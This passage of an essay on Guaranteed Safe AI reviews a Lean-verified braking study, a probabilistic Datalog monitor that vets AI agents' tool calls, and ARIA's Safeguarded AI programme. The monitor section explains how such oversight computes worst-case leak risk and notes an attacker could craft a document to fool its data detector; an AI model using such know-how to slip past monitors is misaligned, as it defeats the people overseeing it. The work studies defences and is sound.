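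The simulator is a much larger gap. Vin and colleagues deliberately treat it as a black box, assuming only that it can produce independent runs from the same distribution, and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The case studies are also simplified. The car's "camera" outputs the true distance plus normally distributed noise, so the test includes no neural network for vision.

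The probability that a contract holds can also be higher than the probability that the system is safe, because runs that break the contract's assumptions count as successes. The car's contract assumes, among other things, that neither car slows down by more than a fixed amount per time step. If 10% of real trips broke an assumption, the probability of keeping a safe distance could be as low as 84.59%.

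The published counts for the car are hard to reconcile with the sensor guarantees. Outside the rated conditions, 197 of 3,643 accepted runs (5.4%) gave an inaccurate distance. If the system never fails within the rated conditions, the failure rate over all scenes should be about 3.6%. But the test over all scenes found 220 failures in 3,594 accepted runs (6.1%), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated sensors may break the guarantees that the analysis assumes, or the two tests may have differed in some other way, though both list the same scenario. Either way, about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points gained come from the lower estimated failure rate, and the rest from having more samples.

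These counts exclude rejected runs, which made up 559 of the 4,153 runs in the test over all scenes. Excluding them is ordinary conditioning if Scenic rejected them for breaking the scenario's stated requirements. If they were failed simulations, excluding them could hide crashes, as dropping runs that time out can.

The printed contract for the car's median filter has a different problem. It defines the output as

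```
min( min( max(d₁, d₂), max(d₁, d₂) ), max(d₂, d₃) )
```

The second maximum should be max(d₁, d₃). For readings of 10, 30 and 11 m, the median is 11 m but this formula gives 30 m, which could stop the car from braking. The error may only be a misprint. If it isn't, Lean has accepted a correct proof that the filter computes this incorrect formula. The accuracy claim in rated conditions would still follow if the second reading came from the radar or the laser.

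### A discrete case: AI agents that handle files

A verifier for software agents can work without continuous variables or a physical simulator. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call before an agent makes it. Its policies are written in Datalog, a simple logic language whose rules derive new facts from old ones.

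In their main example, an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b and tries to email the merged file to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if b is, or if a is and the redaction failed. If the three facts are independent, the probability of a leak is

```
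0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2  =  27.2%
```

But nobody knows that they are independent. The redaction might fail only when a is sensitive and b isn't, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would allow this email under the first calculation and block it under the second. The error can be much larger when failures coincide, as with the two sensors in the same fog. If an agent redacts a file twice with the same tool, the second run may well miss what the first missed.

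The monitor therefore computes an upper probability, using the worst joint distribution in the credal set of distributions that fit the known probabilities. The semantics is simple because each combination of true and false facts is one possible world, the Datalog rules determine what follows in that world, and every set of worlds is an event.

The number of worlds doubles with each fact, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace the exact problem with a relaxation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. For 40 facts, the relaxation uses 861 numbers instead of about a trillion. They prove that the relaxed answer is never below the true worst case. It can be higher, in which case the monitor may block a harmless action.

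This bound also depends on assumptions about the world. A security engineer estimates each tool's failure rate from tests, and the method assumes that attackers can't influence those failures. An attacker could break that assumption by writing a document specifically to fool the personal-data detector. The monitor also checks only the proposed action and the history so far, whereas a GS AI proof would have to cover the agent's future behaviour.

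### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme funds work on a semantics for this kind of safety proof. Dalrymple (2024) set out the programme's original thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. According to the report on its March 2024 workshop, the programme needed a new language because ARIA judged existing languages for digital twins "not adequate" to express probabilistic models of real systems or track their versions, let alone express proofs about neural controllers. These existing languages include Modelica, which describes physical systems with equations, and DTDL, which describes devices and their data.

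In its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), ARIA asked for mathematical representations and formal semantics that computers can work with in practice. These had to cover world models, specifications of how states change over time, neural systems and proofs, as well as small updates to each. The rest of the programme depended on the resulting language. Separate teams would implement it, build its user interface and train AI systems to use it.

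ARIA funded 22 theory projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the intended output as a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. Several projects extend semantics from the table:

- Ohad Kammar's team is developing a calculus based on quasi-Borel spaces, into which other teams could embed their own formalisms.
- Sam Staton's team works on imprecise probability, random dynamical systems and version control.
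- Radu Calinescu's ULTIMATE project aims to combine chance, open choices, discrete and continuous time, and partial observation in one framework.
- Mirco Giacobbe's team develops supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.
- Fernando Rosas studies "leaky" abstractions, which simplify a model at some cost in accuracy.

#### What the second thesis changed

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

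The second programme thesis, from May 2026, moves that money to the tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also gives up on an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", which she now considers less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The goal for the semantics has become broader. Ammann wants a common base for expressing and combining many existing modelling languages, with both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. State spaces could be infinite-dimensional, as long as they are σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact sets cover them. This condition would still exclude some natural spaces, such as the space of all continuous paths over a time interval with the usual distance. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and in May 2026 the reference definition was still a goal.

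Starting with cybersecurity may also postpone the hardest test of this semantics. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, and much of a firewall's correctness can be stated without probabilities.

### Is semantics the bottleneck?

Some critics think GS AI's main problem is the accuracy of its world models rather than their semantics. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal guarantees about the physical world can cover only rough approximations over short periods, and that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model. If he is right, even a perfect semantics would only clarify the meaning of an inaccurate model.

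Ammann defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dalrymple and colleagues had already anticipated part of the objection in the original GS AI paper. Their model has to cover only what the specification needs, and its predictions may be imprecise. They also want people to audit the model's assumptions and monitor them while the system runs. The second ARIA thesis includes such monitoring, which would check whether new observations are consistent with the model. Such checks can catch a gradual change in road conditions, but they may come too late if the first sign of an error is an accident.

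The braking study supports the critics. Its bound allows a failure probability of 5.41%, of which 3.57 percentage points come from the estimated rate of inaccurate distance measurements, 0.84 from the limited number of samples and 1 from the assumption about the brakes. A better semantics would not reduce any of these. Proofs are also becoming faster to write. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the car's Lean proofs by hand, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the similarly complex drone study in minutes. Ammann herself expects that as proofs scale up, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions.

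The file-sharing agent is a counterexample to the stronger claim that only a model's accuracy matters. Even if every probability in that example were exactly right, a semantics that treats the facts as independent would still allow an action that the company's limit might forbid. Semantics matters most when a model leaves something unknown or combines parts built by several teams.

The two problems can be worked on in parallel, but they compete for money and researchers. For a braking system like the one in the case study, better sensor data and a validated simulator would probably improve the guarantee more than a richer semantics. The case for semantics is stronger for software, which people design and can often describe exactly. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, some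 of them on a manned helicopter. This is good evidence for formal verification, but the programme didn't test whether a probabilistic world model can be accurate enough.
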